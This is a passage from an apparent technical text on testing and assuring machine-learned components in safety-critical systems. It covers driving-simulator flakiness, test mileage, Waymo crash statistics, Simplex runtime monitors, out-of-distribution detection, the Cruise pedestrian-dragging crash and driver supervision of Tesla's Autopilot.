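A simulator can also give different results for the same scenario. Many driving simulators run on game engines, which may process events in a slightly different order each time. Greg Chance, Abanoub Ghobrial and colleagues (2022) repeated identical scenarios in CARLA, the simulator in which Bennaceur and colleagues tested their pedestrian detector. The variation between runs was negligible only under some software settings and computer loads.

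In "Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems" (2024), Mohammad Hossein Amini, Shervin Naseri and Shiva Nejati examined five test set-ups in two widely used simulators. Tests with inconsistent results were common, and common enough to change what automated searches for failures reported. The team also trained classifiers to recognise such tests from a single run, which worked with F1 scores of 82% to 96% in three set-ups. (An F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found.)

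If the car fails a scenario in one run out of five, a single run has an 80% chance of passing. Engineers need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Some variation between runs is desirable because real pedestrians don't move exactly the same way twice. But variation caused by a busy processor has no counterpart on the street, so the share of failed runs doesn't estimate how likely the car is to fail there.

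Test results also depend on the simulator. Markus Borg and colleagues (2021) ran the same scenarios for a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators. Both revealed weaknesses, but they differed notably in which safety violations occurred and in how cars and pedestrians moved.

### Domain randomisation

No simulator matches the world exactly, so engineers can train a component in many simulators that are wrong in different ways, a method called domain randomisation. Before each training run, the software draws values for friction, mass, delays, colours, lighting and camera position from wide ranges. If the real world lies within those ranges, it should be one more variation for the trained component.

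The randomised images needn't look realistic. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and the detector located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

In "Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation" (2018), OpenAI tested randomisation on a control task in which a robot hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. The score was the number of consecutive successes, capped at 50. The median was 50 in simulation. On the physical hand, it was 13 for a policy trained with randomisation and zero for one trained without it. Randomisation made the physical hand work, but the simulator still greatly overstated the hand's performance.

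Engineers can use randomisation in testing too. If the braking car stops in simulation at every deceleration between 5.2 and 7 m/s², the argument no longer depends on the deceleration being exactly 6 m/s². It still depends on the engineers' list of things to vary, which leaves out any effect they haven't thought of.

### What measured agreement can support

Engineers can measure how well a simulator agrees with hardware instead of assuming that it does. In "Sim2Real Predictivity" (2020), Abhishek Kadian, Joanne Truong and colleagues tested navigation policies on a real robot in a laboratory and in a simulated copy of the room. With the simulator settings from an earlier competition, the correlation between success in simulation and success in reality was 0.18. One reason was that the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, whereas a real robot stops, and the policies had learned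 to exploit the sliding. After the team adjusted the simulator, the correlation rose to 0.844.

A correlation of this kind helps to choose between policies but does not give a failure rate. For that, engineers can run *n* tests both on hardware and in simulation, plus a very large number in simulation only. They take the average result on hardware and correct it according to whether the *n* shared tests were unusually easy or hard in simulation. With the best correction, the variance of the estimate is

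(1 − ρ²) × σ²/*n*

where σ²/*n* is the variance without any simulation and ρ is the correlation between the two results of the same test. If ρ is 0.9, 100 hardware tests are as informative as about 526 would be alone. If ρ is 0.2, they are as informative as 104. A poor simulator therefore saves almost no work, but with a correction fixed in advance it doesn't bias the estimate either.

Engineers can use conformal prediction to bound, with a chosen probability, the disagreement between simulator and track in a single test. Suppose they compare the braking car's simulated and real stopping positions in 99 paired tests, and the 95th smallest difference is 0.8 m. In a further test drawn in the same way, the real car has at least a 95% probability of stopping within 0.8 m of the simulated position.

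Both claims apply only to the population of tests that the engineers sampled. They are also weak evidence about rare failures. If none of the 99 track tests ended in a collision, the tests give no evidence of how well the simulator predicts collisions, and the 5% of cases where simulator and track disagree may be the situations that cause them.

### How many miles would be enough

Testing on real roads doesn't rely on a simulator, but the sample of driving still has to be large enough to predict behaviour in operation. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how large it has to be.

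If *p* is the probability of a failure per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean record rules out a failure rate of *p* at 95% confidence once this probability has dropped to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Setting *p* to this rate, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, gives an *n* of about 275 million miles. For reported injuries, which occurred at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, *n* is just under 4 million miles.

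These figures apply only if no deaths occur during the test driving. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 578 million. If the death rate is close to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles, because engineers would have to observe roughly 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years for the 275 million miles and about 400 years for the 8.8 billion. They concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving before release.

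In 1993, before robotaxis existed, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, showed that testing cannot demonstrate the reliability aviation requires of flight software. By the same formula, demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours would take about 340,000 years of faultless operation. In a December 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University called the RAND report dated because researchers have since explored many limits of such calculations. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that neither the questions nor the arithmetic was out of date.

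The calculation still holds, but fleets have grown. Waymo now drives about four million miles a week, which adds up to 275 million miles in 16 months. It carries paying passengers on those drives, though, so the evidence comes after the release it was supposed to justify.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and counts every crash, regardless of fault.

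| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that the company must file with NHTSA. The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts, restricted to passenger vehicles on ordinary streets and weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes. It doesn't adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably biases those comparisons slightly against Waymo.

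The published percentages imply about three crashes with serious injuries where human drivers would have had about 58. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three ends at 8.8, which is still 85% below the human figure. The interval assumes that crashes are independent, which is doubtful for cars with the same software, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

The benefit varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% rarer for Waymo cars than for human drivers, but front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% rarer. These include crashes where another driver hits a Waymo car from behind, which its software can do little to prevent.

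Researchers outside the company have found a similar pattern in older data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers between 2021 and 2024 (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The institute's researchers read the reports that all robotaxi companies submitted, removed duplicates, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Injury crashes were 81% rarer than for people, very close to Waymo's own figure.

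The results by city differ more. The institute found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different outcomes and years, and Waymo's weighting by district probably matters most in a city where some streets are much more dangerous than others. The advantage is well supported, but its size depends on the method.

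Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may largely measure the benefit of modern automatic braking. Insurance data partly address this objection. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared 25 million driverless miles with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and found that Waymo's cars had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury. Koopman, also cited in Infobae's report, objects that aggregated figures can serve as public relations that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents. This is a fair objection to using the average as a safety case, but it does not show that the average is wrong.

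David Harkey, the institute's president, considers the US data system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

None of these studies establishes how often the cars are involved in deaths. Waymo doesn't report a separate result for deaths because its total of close to 275 million miles is too few for a statistically significant one. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stationary vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. A count that ignores fault includes this crash, although the Waymo car did nothing wrong. Waymo has also reconstructed past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the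 conflict and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is relevant to deaths, but it depends on how faithful the simulator is.

### Whether old miles count for new software

Waymo's comparison combines all software releases, so its excellent average includes the release that made cars pass stopped school buses. It leaves out freeways, where the company has driven too little for a separate result, and so did not cover the closed freeway lanes of 2026.

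An average over 271 million miles changes slowly after a bad update. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the fleet would have about 11 in four weeks. If an update doubled the rate, an alarm set at 17 crashes would detect the increase in that time about six times in seven, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For serious injuries, which are about 60 times rarer, the same test would take more than four years. Waymo therefore relies on a separate safety case with tests before release, rather than on these statistics, to decide whether a release is safe enough. It later uses the crash record to check that process.

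Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for counting part of the old evidence after an update, because discarding all of it would be wasteful and counting all of it would be reckless. Ordinary Bayesian statistics starts with a full probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. In the conservative version, engineers provide only a few statements they can defend, then calculate with the least favourable distribution that agrees with them.

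*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this to fatal crashes. Suppose engineers are confident to a degree θ, before any road test, that the rate is at most ε, a hundredth of the human rate *p*. In the worst case, the rest of the probability lies just above *p*, where a bad system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the rate is no higher than *p* are at least

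θ/(1 − θ) × e^((*p* − ε)*n*)

A confidence of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1. With θ = 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1 and reach 19 to 1 after 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance. With θ = 0.1, they start at 1 to 9 and take 476 million miles to reach 19 to 1. The shorter distance depends on having good reasons for the initial 90% confidence, such as a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional means.

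For a new software version or a new city, the engineers also state their confidence φ that the new rate is no worse than the old one. If the old version has completed its 69 million miles without a death, the new version needs no further miles when φ is 1, about 19 million when φ is 0.99, and about 170 million when φ is 0.8, which is more than the old version needed.

That last number follows from the premises, absurd as it looks. The calculation for the old version started from 90% confidence that it met the design goal. For the new version, the engineers have claimed only that it is probably no worse, and the 20% doubt leaves room for a dangerous fault that the old miles could not have revealed. An engineer who has independent reasons to trust the new version can add them to the calculation and get a lower number. The result also shows how much a company assumes when it carries its mileage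 over from one release to the next.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example of a change from winter to summer driving. Adverse situations make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer, so the engineers are 90% confident that summer is no worse. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace about 120 summer scenarios. Additional winter driving adds less and less, because doubt about how the two seasons compare limits how much summer testing it can replace. The calculation assumes that the software does not change, and the paper leaves updates to future work.

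These methods also need sufficiently detailed records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either lets a car proceed or intervenes. A log may record four failures in 50,000 decisions without showing which were false alarms and which were missed dangers. They prove that such coarse data can lead even an assessor who tries to be cautious to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Interventions are hard to judge even with detailed logs, because if the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually in a simulator.

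Counts of human takeovers, which California requires companies to report for supervised tests of self-driving cars, are a poor substitute for crash data because nervous drivers take over unnecessarily and inattentive ones miss real dangers. As the software improves, drivers may pay less attention, so takeovers can become rarer without a matching improvement in safety. Extrapolating a falling takeover rate is also unreliable, because the latest software update may break the trend.

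### Many kinds of rare event

Koopman's "The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling" (2018) argues that the number of test miles matters less than how surprises on the road are distributed. Developers commonly drive a car until something goes wrong, fix the problem and resume testing. Whether this makes the car safe depends on how many kinds of surprise there are.

In two imaginary worlds, a car meets a surprise every 10,000 miles on average. The first world has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in a million miles. The second has a million kinds, each occurring once in ten billion miles. In each world, a fleet drives 10 million miles and meets about 1,000 surprises, and its engineers fix every kind they see. In the first world, they have almost certainly seen all 100 kinds, and the expected rate of new surprises drops to about one in 220 million miles. In the second, nearly all of the 1,000 surprises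 were of different kinds, so the engineers have fixed only about a thousandth of the kinds, and a car still meets a surprise about every 10,000 miles.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, rare kinds of surprises together make up a large share of all surprises, as in the second world. Fixing failures one at a time then improves the system only up to a limit. Koopman concluded that a car must also cope with kinds of events that its developers have never seen.

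Engineers can use their own logs to estimate the probability that the next surprise will be of a new kind. A formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of surprises so far. A result near 0 suggests that the next surprise will be of a known kind, and a result near 1 suggests that it will be of a new kind. To apply the formula, engineers have to decide which surprises count as the same kind. For example, a towed pickup facing backwards might be a kind of its own or one of many "vehicles that don't move the way they point".

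The subjects of Waymo's recalls include a pole in an alley, a pickup towed at an angle, chains, deep water and an officer's hand signals. This variety is consistent with a heavy tail, but recalls are not a random sample of surprises. The low rate of serious injuries suggests that the cars get through most surprises without serious harm, whether or not anyone had prepared for them. The heavy-tail argument concerns how fast the remaining risk can fall and doesn't imply that that risk is high today.

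### Attack detectors in water treatment plants

Operators of industrial plants have a much smaller sample than Waymo. They want software that raises an alarm when an attacker manipulates pumps or sensors, but real attacks are rare and companies seldom publish data about them. Researchers therefore rely on test beds. The best known is Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working plant at a university in Singapore. Its main data set contains seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 staged attacks. A learned detector models normal operation and flags departures from it.

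Success on one plant doesn't automatically carry over to another. Ailin Deng and Bryan Hooi (2021) trained a neural network of the same design separately on SWaT and on a water distribution test bed at the same university. More than 97% of its alarms were correct on both, but it flagged 68% of the time that SWaT was under attack and only 40% for the other test bed, so the design itself worked less well there.

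Even normal operation may change between the training and test periods. Federico Turrin, Alessandro Erba and colleagues (2020) analysed three industrial data sets and found that sensors and actuators behaved very differently in the two periods. A detector can then raise alarms when there is no attack, because the plant is running differently.

Some detectors learn from examples of attacks as well as from normal data, and researchers have reported that they detect over 99% of attacks. In "A False Sense of Security?" (2022), Dominik Kus, Eric Wagner, Jan Pennekamp and colleagues pointed out that the tests usually contained the same types of attack as the training data. The relevant test for a detector meant to catch new attacks uses types that were not in its training data. When Kus and colleagues removed a type from training and then tested on it, the detection rates of some approaches fell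 to between 3.2% and 14.7%.

The scoring can mislead too, because many researchers count a whole attack as detected if the software flags any single moment of it. Suppose attacks last ten minutes each and fill 12% of a recording, and a detector flags 1% of all seconds at random. It will flag some moment of nearly every attack and be credited with detecting all 600 seconds of each, which gives it an F1 score of about 0.96 although it uses no data from the plant. Siwon Kim and colleagues (2022) showed that under this rule, random scores could match the best published methods on standard data sets. Even without the rule, an untrained network did about as well as existing detectors.

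Researchers can improve these tests without waiting for real attacks. They can hold back entire types of attack from training, as Kus and colleagues did, count false alarms over weeks of normal operation, and include a random detector for comparison. But researchers still devise the attacks in such tests, and a real attacker who knows the test bed can choose a different one.

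## The assumption that a monitor, a safe stop or a person will catch the failure

The makers of the braking car may accept that its detector will sometimes fail and argue that something else will catch the failure. Engineers often use this argument to justify putting a learned component of doubtful reliability into a critical system. The argument depends on three claims.

- A monitor or a person notices the trouble in time.
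- A safe alternative still exists from the state the system is in by then.
- The alternative works.

Suppose a car's learned detector fails once in 10,000 hours of driving. If the monitor misses 10% of these failures and reacts too late to another 5%, and the backup fails in 1%, then up to 16% go unhandled, or one every 62,500 hours. The monitor and backup together make unhandled detector failures about six times rarer. A perfect backup would hardly improve this, because most of the remaining failures come from the monitor. Engineers also have to measure these percentages on actual detector failures, because glare that blinds the detector may also blind the monitor.

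### The Simplex architecture

In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simple, verified one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains this design and related ones. A Simplex system repeats the following steps many times a second.

1. The primary controller, which may be a neural network, proposes an action.
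2. A monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. If the backup controller could still keep the system safe from that state, the monitor lets the action through.
4. Otherwise the backup takes over. Depending on the design, it hands control back as soon as the danger has passed or only after a separate condition holds, such as a person's approval.

The third step relies on a distinction between allowed and recoverable states. A state is allowed if it breaks no safety rule at that moment. It is recoverable if the backup controller, starting from that state, will keep the system in allowed states forever. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 mph two feet from a wall, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time.

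If the system starts in a recoverable state, it stays in recoverable states, because either the monitor has checked that the next state is recoverable, or the backup is in control and keeps the state recoverable by definition. This proof assumes nothing about the primary controller, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof.

For the braking car, the backup is full braking, which takes 26.25 m from 15 m/s. The monitor has to switch to it while the obstacle is still farther away than that, because the car keeps moving between checks. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the primary controller may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², then by the next check the car could be 1.51 m closer and travelling at 15.2 m/s, from which it needs about 26.85 m to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch at about 28.4 m. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*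 (2020) describes the general form of this precaution, in which engineers shrink the recoverable region by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how long each step lasts.

The detector reports obstacles from 30 m, so the primary controller has about 1.6 m, or a tenth of a second, before the backup takes over. A cautious backup leaves the primary controller little room to act. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that reduces this problem by switching between several backup controllers and calculating during operation which states are recoverable in the current context. The design kept a mobile robot safe under injected faults, and also when the primary controller was a network trained by imitation.

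Verifying the backup in advance can be hard too. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this step with checks during operation. The backup proposes a sequence of actions that ends in a safe state, and the monitor checks the sequence before it lets the primary controller act. If a later check fails, the system carries out the last sequence that passed. With this method, groups of simulated F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

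All these designs require the monitor to have correct information about the state of the system and its surroundings. If the braking car's detector misses the obstacle, the monitor has no distance to check and never switches. The Simplex architecture therefore protects much better against bad decisions than against bad perception.

### Fallbacks that work in aircraft and insulin pumps

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a tight turn over Arizona, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed three times without effect. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

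As Hobbs and colleagues explain, Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path that this recovery manoeuvre would take. It starts the manoeuvre when that path comes too close to the terrain in its stored map. The primary controller here is a person, but the logic is the same as in the Simplex architecture.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot said that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single false pull-up. In a 1995 study, the developers therefore had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They concluded that pilots would not consider the system a nuisance if it acted less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

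The three claims are easier to satisfy for Auto GCAS than for a car. The ground is fixed and mapped, so the monitor doesn't have to recognise anything in a camera image. The sky above is usually empty, so one manoeuvre works almost everywhere. The system can also stay off during landing and aerial refuelling, when the manoeuvre would be dangerous.

As a simple fallback, some insulin pumps stop delivering insulin for up to two hours when a glucose sensor reads too low and the patient doesn't respond. In a 2013 trial with 247 patients, Richard Bergenstal and colleagues found that this function made night-time episodes of low blood sugar about 32% less frequent. A false alarm does little harm because blood sugar rises slowly and the patient can correct it later, whereas a car that stops on a motorway by mistake is in danger within seconds.

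### What a detector of unfamiliar inputs can learn

Engineers who can't check a vision network's answer often check its input instead, assuming that the network is reliable on images like its training images. Most detectors of unfamiliar inputs calculate a score for each image and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Some detectors use the network's confidence in its top answer, which tends to be lower for unfamiliar images. Others measure how far the network's internal representation of the image is from those of the training images.

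The developers have to build such a detector without examples of what it should detect. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, examined when this is possible at all. They call detection learnable if some algorithm A, given *n* familiar examples S, satisfies

E[R(A(S)) − inf R(*h*)] ≤ ε(*n*), with ε(*n*) → 0

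Here R is the expected error on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and inf R(*h*) is the lowest error any available detector *h* could achieve. The same algorithm must succeed for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this if every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is possible, including those in which the two overlap. Suppose the training images include light mist. If the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be dense fog, the best detector accepts mist. If they are mostly thin smoke that looks exactly like mist, the best detector may have to reject it. The training data are the same in both cases, so the algorithm produces the same detector and is wrong in at least one of them.

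A detector may be unable to learn to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones even when the two don't overlap. For detectors based on standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable for all non-overlapping combinations only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are too many possible images for that to be reassuring in practice. The positive results need narrower conditions, such as unfamiliar images differing clearly from familiar ones in content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

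Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even under a weaker definition of learnability that lets the number of examples depend on the particular data. But they prove that detection is learnable under this definition if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than some known distance τ apart. The detector can then accept every input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training data grow.

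For a car, it is hard to find a distance measure that makes the condition true. Pixel distance is unsuitable, as the earlier example of the erased child showed. Distance between a network's internal representations is more meaningful, but the guarantee then depends on the network having learned to represent unfamiliar things differently from familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and the usual benchmarks happen to have convenient properties.

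### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not catch every error, because a network can be wrong about an ordinary image. The detector would also flag unfamiliar images that the network gets right. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should aim to find wrong outputs instead.

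They tested this with two image classifiers for each of three standard datasets. They simulated a perfect detector by rejecting exactly the test images they knew to be unfamiliar. When the unfamiliar images showed objects of unknown classes, this detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, because those errors occurred on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

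The perfect detector also rejected many correct answers. In one example, brightening the images lowered a classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that rejects all the brightened images as unfamiliar loses about four correct answers for every error it prevents. In a car, each correct answer rejected might mean an unnecessary stop.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking changed with what they were meant to detect, so developers who choose a monitor by how well it recognises unfamiliar images may pick the wrong one. Developers can instead use their labelled test data to count how many actual errors each monitor catches. But the count covers only the kinds of error in that data, so it doesn't remove the problem that Fang and colleagues describe.

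### Failure alarms on robot arms

Lee and Har evaluated alarms by whether the robot's task failed. Their own method makes small random changes to the weights of a robot's network and compares the actions that five altered versions propose, while the original network still controls the arm. The alarm goes off if the five disagree strongly, because the training data then probably did not determine what to do in that situation.

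They tested their method on 6,000 simulated runs with altered scenes. One measure was the probability that a failed run gets a higher alarm score than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance. Their method averaged 0.866. A detector of unfamiliar scenes averaged 0.736, ranging from 0.542 in one group of tests to 0.968 in another, as the argument of Guérin and colleagues would suggest.

With its alarm threshold fixed in advance, Lee and Har's method averaged 76% across two measures, the share of failures it detected and the share of successful runs in which it raised no alarm. The alarm typically came a little more than halfway through a run. That may be early enough to stop a robot arm before it drops a cup, but a car has much less time.

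The ranking changed on a real arm that had to pick up a cup of an unfamiliar colour, where the detector of unfamiliar scenes scored 0.948 and Lee and Har's method scored 0.862. The test had only 50 runs of one task, so the difference may not carry over to other tasks. Another possibility is that unfamiliarity is a good sign of failure when a robot has only one task.

Of those 50 runs, 20 failed, far more than any factory would accept. When failures are rare, most alarms are false, as with the cracked bearings. Suppose an alarm detects 90% of failures and also goes off in 5% of successful runs. If one run in 1,000 fails, a factory will have about ten failures in 10,000 runs. The alarm will detect nine of them and also go off in about 500 successful runs, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct.

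A monitor that runs continuously needs a very low false-alarm rate, which is hard to achieve. If a car checks its perception once a second and its makers accept one unnecessary stop per 1,000 hours, no more than one check in 3.6 million can be a false alarm. Calibrating the alarm threshold to that rate by conformal prediction would take at least 3.6 million exchangeable examples. Developers are therefore tempted to make the alarm less sensitive or to delay the response, as Uber did in the car that crashed in Tempe.

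### A safe stop that dragged a pedestrian

A driverless car needs a fallback it can carry out by itself, usually a stop. The standard J3016 calls the result a minimal risk condition, which it defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk need not be minimal, despite the name.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The table combines timings from that investigation with Koopman's reconstruction.

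| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the Cruise car's lane, about 6.6 m ahead |
| −0.25 | The software orders the car to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop with the pedestrian underneath |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | Traction control reacts as a front wheel spins |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the car already moving |
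| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 6 m at up to 7.7 mph |

According to Exponent, the car might not have been able to avoid the collision. Koopman, citing a calculation in the same analysis, replies that it could have stopped in time by braking as soon as the pedestrian entered the lane. At 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s), the car would have had to decelerate immediately at about 5.2 m/s² to stop in 6.6 m, which is possible on a dry road. There was almost no margin for delay, since waiting half a second to brake would have left only about 2.4 m.

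The dragging had a different cause. The car's response to a collision depended partly on where the impact occurred, which the software inferred from the object's tracked position just before the impact. At that moment, the lidar sensors detected little more than the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

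The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to end up. But the map had mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position. If either the location of the impact or the map had been correct, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that explained the crash. In terms of the Simplex architecture, the monitor detected the problem and the car had a safe option, staying still. Instead it pulled over, which was safe only if nobody was under the car. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. According to Koopman, criticism of Cruise cars that had blocked streets may also have led the designers to favour pulling over.

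A much simpler check ended the dragging. The software detected that the car wasn't moving properly because one wheel had turned differently from the others, but it never identified a person as the cause. Without this check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m).

Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision. In this case, the staff connected within five seconds, but the car had stood still for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Waiting would have delayed traffic slightly, and the staff would have had a good chance of preventing the dragging, since they could see and hear what had happened.

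According to Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA, the defect was that a car could pull over when it should have stayed where it was, for instance after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. The recall covered 950 vehicles (NHTSA, 2023). California had already suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because regulators said Cruise hadn't told them that a car had dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

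### Drivers as the fallback

Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot rely on the driver to notice errors. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that people can't stay attentive for long to a process in which almost nothing happens. As a system improves, its driver has fewer reasons to watch and less practice taking over.

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes. By June 2022 it had video of some of these and similar crashes, in which the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

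Nine of those 11 cars had given no attention warning until the final minute. Autopilot checked attention mainly by measuring force on the steering wheel, so a driver could pass the check with a hand on the wheel while looking elsewhere. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs also rely on an easier measurement, since they check whether an input is unfamiliar rather than whether the model's output is wrong.

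In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles, nearly all it had sold in the United States. It disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but installed software that gave more prominent warnings, made stricter checks, and could suspend a driver's use of Autopilot after repeated inattention.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which it closed in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. These crashes show that supervision fails, but not how often, because there is no crash report when a driver catches an error in time.

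The agency immediately opened a new inquiry into whether the recall was adequate. Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, and Tesla soon reported 20 crashes of cars with the new software. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot was reaching for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, and the company said it would appeal.

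Other manufacturers have similar problems. In 2024 the IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 driver-assistance systems, including how well they monitor the driver's attention. It found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

Even attentive drivers need time to take over. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of takeovers, mostly in driving simulators, and found a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds. At 30 m/s, a car travels 82 m in that time. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) let 26 drivers take over without urgency, their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

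Most of these experiments began with a clear takeover request. A system that overlooks an obstacle issues no request, so the driver must first notice the error. The mean takeover time is also the wrong figure for a safety case, because it doesn't show how many drivers take too long. If a design allows three seconds and one driver in ten needs longer, the fallback fails in a tenth of the cases.

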